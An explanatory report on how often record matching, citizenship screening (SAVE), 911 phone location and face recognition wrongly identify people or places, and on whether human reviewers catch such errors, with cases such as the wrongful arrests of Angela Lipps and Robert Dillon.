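The last two rows are an extrapolation. A sensible agency linking ten million people would use names and addresses as well as dates, which would make f far smaller. But f would have to be about a thousand times smaller for the precision at ten million people to match the precision at 10,000, and a test on the small file can't show whether it is. A vendor who quotes a false-match rate should therefore also give the size of the file.

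Stricter matching rules help, but a larger population can cancel out the gain. The strictest rules in the Australian study required hospital leave from a care home to match on both its start and end dates, and ignored leave for social reasons. For 35,000 people, this cut the estimated maximum from 5.87% to 2.14%, which was still higher than under the ordinary rules for 10,000 people. Allowing a gap of up to two days between leaving hospital and entering care raised the maximum to 9.36%. An operator might accept this increase to avoid missing people whose admission a clerk recorded a day late.

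The rate also depends on how alike the people are. When the study assumed that birth dates were spread evenly over 30 years, the estimate for 35,000 people fell by half, to 2.93%. Care home residents are mostly of similar ages, so they share birth dates more often than people in general. A rate from a mixed population could be much too optimistic for a school, a nursing home or a prison.

### Measuring errors when nobody knows the truth

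Bhatt and colleagues could ask the organisations that held the original records. Often nobody has a list of correct answers, so people usually inspect pairs of records instead. Harron and colleagues note that a reviewer may recognise Beth as a form of Elizabeth, or see that 31 December 1999 and 1 January 2000 are only a day apart, when the software has treated them as plain disagreements. But a reviewer who sees only the same two records as the software still can't tell apart identical twins with the same initial.

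Matching software can also estimate its own errors by adding up the probability that each match is false. If it accepts 100 matches at a probability of 95% each, the estimate is five false matches. Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage*, report that these match probabilities tend to be too high, so the estimate of false matches is too low. An agent that relied on such a probability would act more often than it should.

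Robach and colleagues propose planting fake people in the data. They generate synthetic records with realistic combinations of details, add them to the larger file, and run the linkage as usual. Any link between a real record and a fake one must be false. The number of such links then shows how many false links to expect among the real records:

estimated share of false links = (links to fakes × real records in the larger file / fakes) / links between real records.

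Suppose an agency adds 10,000 fake records to a file of 100,000 people. The software makes 20,000 links between real records and 40 links to fakes. Since there are ten times as many real records as fakes, the agency should expect about 400 false links among the 20,000, or 2%. It should repeat the exercise with new fakes, because the count varies by chance, and in small files the estimate can exceed 100%.

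The method works with any matching software, and the agency can use its own full file, so it doesn't have to extrapolate from a smaller one. Its weakness is that the fake records have to resemble real people in the right ways. If the generator creates each record independently, it may produce too few twins and relatives who share an address, and the test would then miss some of the most likely mix-ups.

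Missed matches are harder to count than false matches. A reviewer can estimate the number of false matches by sampling the links the software declared, but missed matches are scattered among the pairs it rejected. Two files describing the same 10,000 people produce 100 million possible pairs. If the software missed 500 true matches, only about one rejected pair in 200,000 would be a missed match, and a reviewer who checked 2,000 rejected pairs at random would have a 99% chance of finding none.

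Reviewers are more likely to find missed matches if they check pairs of records that almost agree, such as those that differ only in surname. This won't find someone whose name, address and recorded birth date have all changed or contain errors. Missed matches are much easier to count when everyone in one file should also appear in the other. For example, every child in a study of births should have a birth registration, so an unlinked child is probably a missed match.

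People sometimes treat a missed match as a fact about the person. Harron and colleagues describe studies that link patients to a disease registry and classify anyone without a link as free of the disease. An agent could make the same mistake if it found no allergy record under a misspelt name and concluded that the patient has no allergies. Setting a high matching threshold to avoid false matches makes this error more likely.

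### Whose records go wrong most often

An overall error rate can hide large differences between people. If the false-match rate were 1% for nine-tenths of a population and 21% for the rest, the overall rate would be 3%.

Randall, Ferrante and colleagues (2018), in *How do socio-demographic differences in administrative records affect the quality*, compared how accurately records were linked for different groups in four large Australian hospital and emergency datasets. Staff had already established the correct matches through extensive manual review. Most gaps between groups were small, and they varied a good deal between datasets. Linkage was consistently worse for people in remote areas and for those born after 1980. In some datasets it was also worse for women, for middle-aged people compared with the elderly, and for people of lower socioeconomic status.

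Changing the threshold generally did not change these gaps. An operator who raises the threshold to protect people from false matches will probably still leave the same groups worse off than everyone else. Better records for those groups, or an extra identifier, seem more promising.

Christen and Schnell (2023) note in *Thirty-three myths and misconceptions about population data* that women who change both surname and address when they marry are especially hard to link to their earlier records. Twins, by contrast, are at risk of false matches.

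Names transliterated from another alphabet can cause both missed and false matches. One clerk may write Mohammed and another Muhamad for the same man. Software that requires identical spelling will miss the match, while software that ignores vowels and doubled letters will find it but will also match him to other men with similar names. False matches are more likely in communities where many people share a few surnames, because a common surname is weak evidence that two records describe the same person.

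Some records don't describe a real person. Christen and Schnell mention entries that staff created to test software or train colleagues, such as "Tony Test" of "Testville", and never deleted. A person would recognize the name as fake, but data-cleaning software struggles to detect such records because their creators made them look realistic. Real people also give false details on purpose, sometimes to hide from the police or just to avoid advertising.

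### Two cases in which a match led to action

From the mid-2000s, Kansas ran the Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, which compared the voter rolls of participating states to find people registered in more than one. It reported a potential duplicate when two registrations shared a first name, last name and date of birth.

A name and date of birth are not distinctive enough to reliably tell people apart in a national file. Suppose 5,000 voters are called John Smith, with birth dates spread evenly over 60 years. They form about 12.5 million pairs, and there are about 21,900 possible birth dates, so roughly 570 pairs would share one. With 10,000 John Smiths, about 2,280 pairs would.

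In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel, Meredith and colleagues estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election. They thought the true rate might be lower because electronic records of who voted contain small errors. They also assessed a proposal to delete the older of two registrations with the same name and birth date. Using data from states that shared Social Security numbers, they found that this could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

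The 300 lost votes would not necessarily all result from false matches. Someone who moves to another state and registers there may leave an old registration behind, which is neither fraud nor mistaken identity. If she then votes once, using the older registration, deleting it would block a legitimate vote even though the match was correct. Before deleting a registration, officials would need to establish both that the two records belong to one person and that the older one is out of use. Without those checks, the policy makes sense only if one double vote is considered as bad as 300 lost votes.

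*TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021, arose from software that compared only first and last names. The credit agency TransUnion sold a service that alerted businesses when a customer's name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans generally may not do business. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after receiving such an alert, and his wife bought the car instead.

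TransUnion could have cleared many innocent namesakes by comparing birth dates. The alert reported only that the names matched, which was true, but the dealer treated Ramirez as though he might be the man on the list.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could seek damages for TransUnion's failure to ensure accuracy. The other 6,332 could not, although their files contained the same kind of misleading alert. This weakens the incentive for organisations that use agents to correct false matches early. A false match may stay in their records for years before it costs them anything, and an agent can then act on it in seconds.

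### Citizenship checks on voter rolls

A much larger test began in 2025, when American states started checking their voter rolls with SAVE, short for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements. The federal system dates from 1987 and originally checked whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that election offices had rarely used it because they had to check people one at a time and enter an immigration number they seldom had. In 2025, the government connected SAVE to Social Security and State Department records, let states upload thousands of voters at once, and allowed searches by Social Security number or just its last four digits.

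The change also altered who was searched for. Searches by immigration number cover only people who have dealt with the immigration authorities, whereas nearly everyone on a voter roll is a citizen. Even if the system wrongly flags only a tiny fraction of citizens, they can then make up a large share of everyone it flags.

According to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the government told the Court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. Stella's *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* reports on a later study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, which found that SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked and that 22% of those flagged were citizens. The centre thinks the true share is probably higher.

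Multiplying the two figures gives about one wrongly flagged citizen per 25,000 voters checked. SAVE wrongly flags very few of the voters it checks, but more than a fifth of its flags are wrong. That fraction applies only to the voters it flagged, although Nissenbaum (2026) writes in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters in four jurisdictions.

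The government's accuracy figure is of little use for estimating either rate. The Washington Times (2026) reported that SAVE's measured accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and that the Department of Homeland Security had lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The figure measures how often staff verified records correctly in manual reviews. The implied 2% error rate can't apply to voters, since 2% of 65 million is 1.3 million people, about 45 times as many as SAVE flagged in total.

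Texas has published some of the most detailed results. The counts below come from the state's September 2026 announcement, as quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). Only the referral counts come from another source, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026).

| Texas voters | Number |
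|---|---|
| Checked with SAVE | About 18 million |
| Flagged as potential noncitizens | 2,724 |
| Later shown to be citizens | 578 |
| Shown to be citizens by passport data added to SAVE after the first check | 506 (of the 578) |
| Referred for investigation | 117 |

The 578 are 21% of the people flagged, close to the think tank's 22%. This share is a minimum, because some citizens may never have answered the letter asking for proof. The state referred the 117 for investigation of noncitizen voting, which does not confirm that they are noncitizens. These figures don't show the status of the other 2,000 or so.

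Most of the known errors in Texas came from missing information rather than from confusing two people. For 506 of the 578 voters, SAVE lacked passport information that later showed they were citizens. The effect resembles a missed match, because proof of citizenship existed but the search did not find it, and officials treated its absence as a reason for suspicion. A check that compared lookalike candidates would not have helped these voters, because SAVE may well have found the right person's record but had out-of-date information about them.

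Texas also had independent evidence in its own files. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that hundreds of flagged voters had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, requires proof of citizenship and keeps copies. The state sent the list of flagged voters to counties in October 2025, before it had finished comparing the list with those files. An investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that the state told county officials to demand proof of citizenship and remove anyone who did not reply within 30 days. Contreras (2026) reported in *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* that in July 2026 the state told counties to immediately reinstate anyone they had removed who had already shown the department proof of citizenship.

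The number of known mistakes rose as people looked harder. Early on, a state spokesperson told The Texas Tribune that counties had confirmed the citizenship of "a handful" of voters and that the process was working as it should. The Tribune and ProPublica then found at least 87 wrongly flagged voters in 29 counties, including all three flagged in Duval County. The official count eventually reached 578. An agency that relies on complaints to measure its error rate will probably underestimate it badly.

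Officials have also presented flagged records as confirmed cases. In December 2025, a senior Justice Department official said that checks of 47.5 million records had found several thousand noncitizens enrolled to vote. The department declined to comment when NPR asked whether these were confirmed or only potential noncitizens (*Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*, 2025). *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026) reports that most of the roughly 2,500 people the federal government counted as noncitizen voters in Georgia had only applied to register and were never on the rolls. The government was therefore wrong to call them voters, even if SAVE was right about their citizenship.

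A federal judge blocked the expanded system in June 2026 on privacy grounds, and the Supreme Court allowed its use again on 25 September while the case continues. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, objected that the majority had ignored the risk that states would cancel the voter registrations of recently naturalised citizens. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, Richer (2026) expects little effect on elections and thinks the decision might slightly improve the voter rolls.

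SAVE can be useful even though its flags are unreliable. It narrowed 18 million Texas voters to 2,724 who needed a closer look, which no office could have done by hand. Friedman and Orey report that an audit of more than two million records in Utah identified 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones. The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only test of citizenship but has value as a first screen. An agent with the power to cancel registrations based on these flags would be using SAVE to make the final decision.

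### Language models as record matchers

Most of these errors come from software that compares fields by fixed rules or statistical weights. A language model can also draw on general knowledge, so it may recognise that Beth is short for Elizabeth or that two spellings are of the same Arabic name. In *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2025), Peeters, Steiner and Bizer found that the best language models, given few or no examples, performed about as well as older models trained on thousands of labelled pairs, and better on unfamiliar items.

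Those tests covered products and academic publications, so they don't provide a false-match rate for people. Listings for the same camera can often be matched by model number, but two different women called Maria Garcia may have the same birth date. The entity-binding trial, in which agents chose the wrong target in about a quarter of runs, doesn't provide a rate for people either, because it included events and documents as well.

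Stronger models will probably miss fewer matches when records differ because of nicknames, typing errors or transliteration, but they can't recover information that is absent from the records. A model can't tell from an identical name and birth date alone whether two records belong to one person, and a better model could not have supplied the passport information missing from SAVE. The number of wrong pairs will also still grow as files get larger.

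A language model can also make a false match more convincing, because it can write a plausible explanation for it as easily as for a true one. Planting fake people, as Robach and colleagues do, tests the matches without relying on the explanations. A company could add fake employees to a copy of its staff directory, give the agent requests about real ones, and count how often it picks a fake one.

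## How accurately a phone's location identifies a place

A phone's estimate of its own position is always off by some distance. An agent that sends help has to work out from that estimate which door to send it to, and the error does harm if the agent picks the wrong one. The American 911 system can help show how often that might happen, because regulators have set limits on the error. In its 2020 rules on vertical location, the FCC estimated that people make 240 million 911 calls a year and that in many areas at least 80% of them come from wireless phones.

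### How a phone estimates where it is

When someone dials 911 on a mobile phone, the network can identify which cell tower picked up the call. This narrows the search to the area the tower serves, which may be a few city blocks or many square miles of farmland. To get a more precise location, the phone times the signals that reach it from navigation satellites and works out its distance from each. This works well under open sky but poorly indoors, where walls weaken and reflect the signals.

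Indoors, the phone can instead estimate its position from several nearby Wi-Fi access points, without connecting to any of them, because other phones have already recorded roughly where each one is. Many phones also have a barometer, which helps estimate height. Air pressure falls by only about 0.12 hectopascals per metre, so moving up one floor changes the reading by less than half a hectopascal. A passing storm changes it by far more, and the software has to correct for both the weather and sensor errors.

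Google's and Apple's emergency location services combine these sources on the phone itself. This kind of handset-based location is more accurate than the older methods, particularly indoors. In its 2025 notice, the FCC reported that carriers used it for 17% of 911 calls in six test cities in 2017 and 80% in 2022.

A phone's location estimate should come with a radius of uncertainty. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *911 Service*, a call centre can ask carriers for this radius at 90% confidence. If the radius is 30 metres, the caller should be within 30 metres of the reported point in nine calls out of ten. In the remaining calls, the caller is farther away, and the radius doesn't show by how much.

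The radius of a location estimate means little without its confidence level. If errors follow a bell curve in each direction, an estimate with a 30-metre radius at 90% confidence has a radius of only about 16 metres at 50%. An agent comparing two location services could easily choose the less accurate one because its radius is smaller, even though that radius is given at a lower confidence level. The software also estimates the radius itself, without measuring how far the phone actually is from the reported location.

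### What the rules allow

For 80% of wireless 911 calls, the rules require carriers to supply either coordinates within 50 metres of the phone horizontally or a dispatchable location, which is a street address plus the flat, room or similar detail needed to find the caller. If carriers supply height, it must be accurate to within 3 metres, up or down, for 80% of calls from phones able to measure it.

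A circle with a radius of 50 metres covers about 7,850 square metres, enough for about fifteen house plots of 500 square metres each. A range of 3 metres up and 3 metres down usually includes parts of three floors. If apartment blocks covered 40% of the circle and each flat took up 80 square metres, the three floors would contain nearly 120 flats, and a carrier could meet both limits without narrowing the location any further.

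Many calls may miss at least one of the two limits. If each limit holds in exactly 80% of calls from capable phones, both hold in 60% to 80% of those calls. The figure would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% if horizontal and vertical errors were independent, but they probably aren't, since a caller deep inside a building may be hard to locate both horizontally and vertically.

The rules set no limit on the error for the remaining 20% of calls. A position five kilometres off, which would send an ambulance crew to the wrong town, counts as a miss just like one 60 metres off, which would have the crew searching the next street.

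Phones are often accurate to well within 50 metres, so the limits describe the minimum accuracy a carrier must provide rather than the accuracy of a typical call. But an agent can't assume that a particular call is typical, so it needs the accuracy radius for that call.

### From a circle to one address

The FCC draws on guidelines from NENA, an association of 911 professionals, to describe reverse geocoding. The software first matches the phone's horizontal position to an address database. It then converts the phone's height into a height above the ground, and that into a floor.

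The first step can discard the uncertainty. The software receives a point and a radius but looks up only the point, and it returns an address such as "279 Bedford Avenue" that looks the same whether the radius was 5 metres or 500. An agent that passes on this address presents an uncertain position as a definite one, much as it does with a person when it replaces "Sarah, probably the one in sales" with an employee number.

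The table estimates how often the reported point falls on the caller's plot. The estimates assume that location errors follow a bell curve, that plots are squares of 500 square metres with no roads between them, and that every position on the ground is equally likely before the phone reports.

| Radius at 90% confidence | Area of circle, in plots | Chance that the plot under the point is the right one |
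|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.6 | About 70% |
| 20 metres | 2.5 | About 45% |
| 30 metres | 5.7 | About 28% |
| 60 metres | 22.6 | About 9% |

Under the same assumptions, a service that barely met the 50-metre limit in 80% of calls would have a 90% confidence radius of about 60 metres. The address at the reported point would then be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

Even with the 10-metre circle, which is smaller than a single plot, the reported point is in the wrong plot about 30% of the time. The point often falls near a boundary, where a small error puts it on the neighbour's side. Roads, gardens and larger plots would change these figures somewhat. On a farm with one house, a 60-metre radius may be more than enough.

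The FCC's notice cites a warning from NENA, a public safety group, that a position within the 50-metre limit may be on the correct floor but the wrong side of the street. The International Association of Fire Chiefs accepts that 50 metres may be enough for a call centre to work out an address, but warns that it can also send crews to the wrong building.

Whether a 9% chance is good enough depends on the action. In the earlier example with made-up gains and losses, sending an ambulance was worthwhile at any chance above 4.8%. A crew that reaches the wrong house can also knock on doors nearby. An armed raid needed a 99% chance, so even the 10-metre circle would fall far short.

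An agent could avoid the false precision by looking up the whole circle instead of its centre. It would list every address inside, mark the most likely ones, and give the dispatcher the list and the radius. A 20-metre circle in a street of houses might contain four or five addresses. The dispatcher could read them to the caller or send the crew to the middle of the group.

Newer Wi-Fi standards should locate phones more precisely. The FCC's *Modernizing the 911 Framework* (2026), a draft inquiry into the 911 system, cites one standard that can locate a device to within a metre and another to within 10 centimetres. But these standards work by measuring distances to access points, so someone has to know where the access points are. To match a precise position to flat 4B, the software also needs a floor plan that labels the flats.

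### Why a height is hard to use

The rules require carriers to report height above the ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical surface that approximates the shape of the Earth. A dispatcher might learn that a caller in Denver is at 1,612 metres, which doesn't help until someone subtracts the height of the ground. If the ground there is at 1,597 metres, the caller is 15 metres above it.

The dispatcher still has to convert a height of 15 metres into a floor number. That height is five floors above the ground if each storey is 3 metres high, but only about four in an office block with 4-metre storeys. Digital building plans would identify the floor where they exist and are up to date, but using them costs more than assuming a standard storey height.

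APCO, an association of public safety communications officials, told the FCC in 2024 that few call centres had the resources even to explore using these heights. In its 2025 notice, the FCC accepted that the heights reaching call centres were often unusable because they were imprecise or in an awkward format. It proposed requiring carriers to convert them to height above the ground and send both the original and converted figures. The US Geological Survey offers free ground heights for the whole country on a grid of about 10 metres, so the conversion itself costs little.

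The conversion can add another error, because the software subtracts the ground height at the phone's estimated location. On a street that rises one metre in ten, a horizontal error of 50 metres changes the ground height by 5 metres, more than a whole floor, even if the barometer is perfect. NENA's guidelines, as the notice quotes them, advise using such conversions only internally and not passing the results to the next organisation. That seems wise for agents too, since a program that receives "floor 5" can't recover the original measurement.

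### What the tests measured

The 3-metre limit came from tests in which the testers knew each phone's true location. The FCC's 2020 order describes 2018 trials of two companies' barometer-based systems, with six handsets each. NextNav's system placed 80% of calls within 1.8 metres of their true height and 94% within 3 metres. Polaris Wireless's system placed 80% within 4.8 metres, and the company calculated that better sensor calibration would have reduced this to 2.8 metres.

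The carriers had proposed a looser limit of 5 metres. Apple objected that the test conditions were very different from the way people use phones, so the results did not show that 3 metres was achievable in practice. The FCC replied that the trials had used handsets on sale to the public in several regions and kinds of building, and that no test could reproduce every real situation. Both points seem fair. The tests showed that the technology could meet the limit, but not how often it does so for callers.

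The industry's test programme evaluated Google's and Apple's location systems between December 2021 and May 2022. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, reported that the two systems together came within 3 metres for at least 80% of wireless 911 calls. Based on this result, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon certified in June 2022 that they complied. Each had paid $100,000 the year before to settle an investigation into whether it had met the first deadline.

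That 80% is a weighted average. Testers placed calls in four kinds of area, from dense city centres to countryside, and recorded how often each system came within 3 metres. The carriers then weighted each area's result by its share of real 911 calls. The example below applies the same method to invented figures.

| Kind of area | Share of real 911 calls | Test calls within 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
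| Dense urban | 5% | 60% |
| Urban | 20% | 70% |
| Suburban | 60% | 88% |
| Rural | 15% | 90% |
| **Weighted average** | | **83%** |

A carrier with these results would pass, although two in five test calls from dense city centres missed the limit. Suburbs count most in the average because most 911 calls come from there, but knowing a caller's floor matters most among tall buildings. The FCC objected to the averaging for this reason and proposed requiring a system to pass in each kind of area separately. Combining Google's and Apple's results raises a similar problem, because a good score for one can hide a poor score for the other.

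Outsiders can't check how much the averaging mattered because the test reports are confidential. APCO and NENA have seen some of the results, but strict non-disclosure agreements limit what they can do with them.

The quarterly reports that carriers file on "live call data" mostly record which technology located each call. Nobody compares the reported position with the caller's true one, and the FCC concluded that these data give no information about how well the height systems perform in real calls. The reports also don't separate indoor calls from outdoor ones. They supply the weights for the average, but all the evidence about accuracy comes from the test calls.

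Call centres could collect better evidence. The rules require carriers to keep each call's uncertainty data for two years and provide it on request. A centre could take 400 calls for which the crew recorded where it found the caller, and count how many callers were inside the stated circle. If the stated uncertainty is correct, about 360 should be. Fewer than about 345 would be a strong sign that the circles are too small. The sample would leave out callers who were never found, whose locations may include some of the worst errors, and the centre would have to allow for callers who had moved since the call.

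### Addresses that arrive with the call

A carrier can avoid reverse geocoding if it already knows the address. APCO still considers a dispatchable location public safety's preferred solution, and since January 2022 carriers have had to provide one when technically feasible.

Wireless 911 calls rarely come with a dispatchable location. In carriers' reports for 2023 and part of 2024, the FCC counted 310,542 calls that did, or about 0.9%. The FCC's notice describes this as a share of all wireless 911 calls, but a footnote suggests that it is a share of only the calls with height data. If so, the share of all wireless 911 calls is even lower.

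The industry had originally agreed to build a national database of Wi-Fi access points and similar devices, with each one's street address and position inside the building. When a phone detected a listed device, the call centre could then have seen which floor and room to send help to. The carriers abandoned the project in early 2020, citing trouble with testing and a lack of participation by other companies.

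The address sent with an emergency call may be precise but wrong. According to a 2023 report by an FCC advisory council, emergency calls over Wi-Fi rely heavily on an address that the customer registered earlier. If she has moved and forgotten to update it, the carrier could send the dispatcher her old address, down to the flat. Small indoor cell stations have the same weakness, and the FCC has asked whether the network would detect that a customer had moved one to a new home.

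The regulations require the carrier to validate the street address and, as far as possible, corroborate it against other location information before sending it. In 2025, the FCC was still asking carriers how they did so. Confirming only that an address exists would not show whether the customer has moved.

The phone's coordinates are better evidence because they don't come from the customer's account. Even with an accuracy radius of 60 metres, they would reveal that the registered address was on the other side of town. They couldn't show that the customer had moved two doors down, or from the third floor to the ninth if the height was missing. An agent should therefore treat a match between the coordinates and the registered address as evidence of the neighbourhood, and use other evidence to confirm the exact building and floor.

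In 2020, the FCC found no standard for stating how uncertain a dispatchable location (the address sent with an emergency call) is, and it asked about this again in 2025. For now, a call centre can request the uncertainty of the coordinates that accompany the address, but this is a poor guide to whether the flat number is right.

Someone who texts 911, perhaps because they can't speak safely, may be harder to locate than someone who calls. In 2019 the FCC decided it was too early to require the same location data for texts as for calls. Text providers must send an address automatically if that is technically feasible. If it isn't, they may either ask the user to enter one or send the best position available at reasonable cost.

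### Whether the rules have changed

The FCC's 2025 proposals were not in force by 13 August 2026, when the regulations still required height above the ellipsoid and contained the 50-metre and 3-metre limits. APCO's *public filings* list no FCC decision or other entry on wireless location after APCO's comments of June 2025. The 911 rules that the FCC (2026) adopted on 25 June deal with network failures and the transfer of calls between systems.

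The draft inquiry that the FCC circulated in September 2026 covers much more than location, including which new services should have to support 911. It sets comment deadlines in mid-November and mid-December. An inquiry comes before any proposed rule, so it would not by itself make a phone's position more accurate.

### AI tools in call centres

The same draft reports that 911 authorities are adding AI tools and other software to help receive, process and analyse emergency information. It mentions the AI tools briefly and gives no error rates there.

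Tests of an AI call-taker should count wrong addresses, because a small error rate per word can add up. If the software transcribes each of five words in an address correctly 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole address right only about 90% of the time. Tests should also separate cases where the software asked the caller to repeat the address from those where it sent a crew to the wrong address without asking.

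An address database would miss many of these mistakes. If a caller says "fifteen Mill Lane" and the software transcribes "fifty", the database won't catch the error when both houses exist. The phone's position is more helpful. If the plots are 15 metres wide and the odd and even numbers are on opposite sides of the road, the two houses are about 260 metres apart, so a circle of 60 metres will usually tell them apart. If the caller said "flat fifteen" and the software transcribed "flat fifty" in the same block, the circle can't distinguish them, and the software should read the number back.

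The spoken address and the phone's position can differ even when both are correct, because the caller may not be at the emergency. A driver who reports a crash may be a mile past it before anyone answers, and a daughter may call about her father in another city. If an agent always trusted the phone, it would send the ambulance to the daughter instead of her father. An agent should ask where help is needed before choosing between the two locations.

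The FCC's draft notes that some watches and cars can detect an emergency and contact 911 for a person who is unable to call. These alerts can save lives, but false alarms take up a good deal of time. If the person is unconscious, the agent cannot ask where they are and has only the device's position. It can still send a crew at once, provided it passes on the circle of uncertainty around that position and any height estimate, so that the crew knows how many doors it may have to try.

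## Whether human reviewers catch a wrong match

Someone who approves a match in advance has to spot a mistake from a file or a screen, whereas an ambulance crew that knocks on the wrong door soon finds out. Supporters of requiring human approval for each consequential action believe reviewers can catch wrong matches often enough to matter, but critics doubt it. The best-documented failures come from American police work, where several people often review a match before an arrest.

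### Angela Lipps and the Fargo bank frauds

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false identification to take money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo searched for her with Clearview AI, face recognition software that draws on billions of photographs from the internet. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that the software suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother living more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee.

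West Fargo police had searched with the photograph on a fake ID, which may show someone other than the person carrying it. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, later admitted that his detectives had wrongly assumed the search included surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). If the forger had copied a picture of Lipps from social media, the software would have correctly identified the woman in the photograph, but the police would still have had the wrong woman. That is only a possibility, but it means more accurate software might not have prevented the arrest.

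West Fargo's detectives decided they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. But Tom's Hardware reports that a Fargo detective compared the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures, and concluded from her facial features, body type and hair that she was the culprit. Lipps's legal complaint alleges that she and the suspect differed in build, facial features and tattoos, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

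The complaint also alleges that the detective, Lucas Heck, knew Lipps lived in Tennessee and that he did not disclose that the match came from the fake ID (Carmenaty, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*).

| Who could have stopped the error | What they apparently relied on | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| West Fargo detectives | The software's suggestion | Charged nobody |
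| Fargo detective | The suggestion, and pictures of Lipps and the suspect | Sought charges |
| Prosecutor | The police investigation | Filed charges |
| Judge | The case the prosecutor forwarded | Issued a warrant |
| Arresting officers | The warrant | Arrested Lipps |
| Defence lawyer | Lipps's bank records | Got the charges dropped |

*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) reports that Zibolski at first defended the arrest by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had both reviewed the case. But both seem to have relied on what the police gave them. The arresting officers had even less chance of catching the mistake, because they had to find the Angela Lipps named in the warrant and she was the person they arrested.

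A US Marshals task force arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. According to the dates in her complaint, as Carmenaty gives them, she left jail on the night of 24 December after 163 days, or just over five months, though many reports say six. Fargo police say she arrived at the North Dakota jail on 30 October, so she spent 108 of those days in Tennessee and 55 in North Dakota.

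The false match may not explain all of Lipps's time in jail in Tennessee. The complaint itself says authorities there were resolving alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. Fargo police told Sottile they could not determine whether a probation violation or Lipps fighting extradition caused the delay. In North Dakota, she was held on the fraud charges because she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond.

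Fargo police say they learned only on 5 December that Lipps was in custody, but her lawyers say they have seen an email about her arrest sent to various North Dakota law enforcement personnel on 14 July. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. The prosecutor heard about the defence's evidence on 12 December, and she was freed 12 days later.

A lawyer named Wessler told A&E that police had the perpetrator's fingerprints and DNA, and could have checked Lipps's alibi or sought a warrant for her phone's location history before arresting her.

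Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million on 15 September 2026. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). Zibolski had acknowledged "investigative errors" in March and apologised to the community, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The prosecutor dropped the charges, but the state can file them again.

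### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Robert Dillon's case shows how a second check can make a false match look stronger. On 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer photographed a screen showing the security footage. Dillon's lawyers believe the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used these photographs for its face search, according to *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach, First Amended Complaint* (2026). The complaint is also the source for the allegations below.

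A sergeant told the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, that the search had found a "93% match" to Dillon. O'Connell allegedly did not learn how many other people the search had returned or how they had scored. The state database available to the sheriff's office held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If another person scored 92%, Dillon's 93% gave little reason to prefer him as the match.

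O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said police had the wrong man and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. O'Connell could have checked the footage for the scar, but the complaint alleges that he did not, and that he did not record the call in his file.

In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who knew the suspect as a regular customer. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100%" sure. But Dillon was in the line-up only because he resembled the suspect, so her choice was little further evidence that the match was right.

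The prosecutor and the judge therefore read about a high score and a confident witness who seemed to agree with it. The application allegedly left out evidence in Dillon's favour, including the phone call and the number-plate search. A conscientious judge might well have approved it, because reading it more slowly would not have revealed what was missing.

Police arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. The complaint lists the time between the two events as 69 days, but the dates in it are 59 days apart.

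Dillon sued in June 2026. Jacksonville Beach police have said only that prosecutors alone decide whether to proceed with a warrant. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, told ABC News that its training makes clear that results are "never 'matches'" and that liability rests with any officer who treated a result as enough for an arrest (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). The original complaint, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach, Complaint* (2026), named the office as a defendant, but the July amendment does not.

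When Dillon protested at his door, the arresting deputy told him that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". An extra reviewer may add no protection if they assume that somebody else has checked the match.

### An alert that reviewers cancelled

Sometimes reviewers catch a wrong match and the action goes ahead anyway. In October 2025, an AI system that scans school cameras for guns flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Sottile recounts that the system had mistaken an empty bag of Doritos for a gun, and that armed police handcuffed and searched the student.

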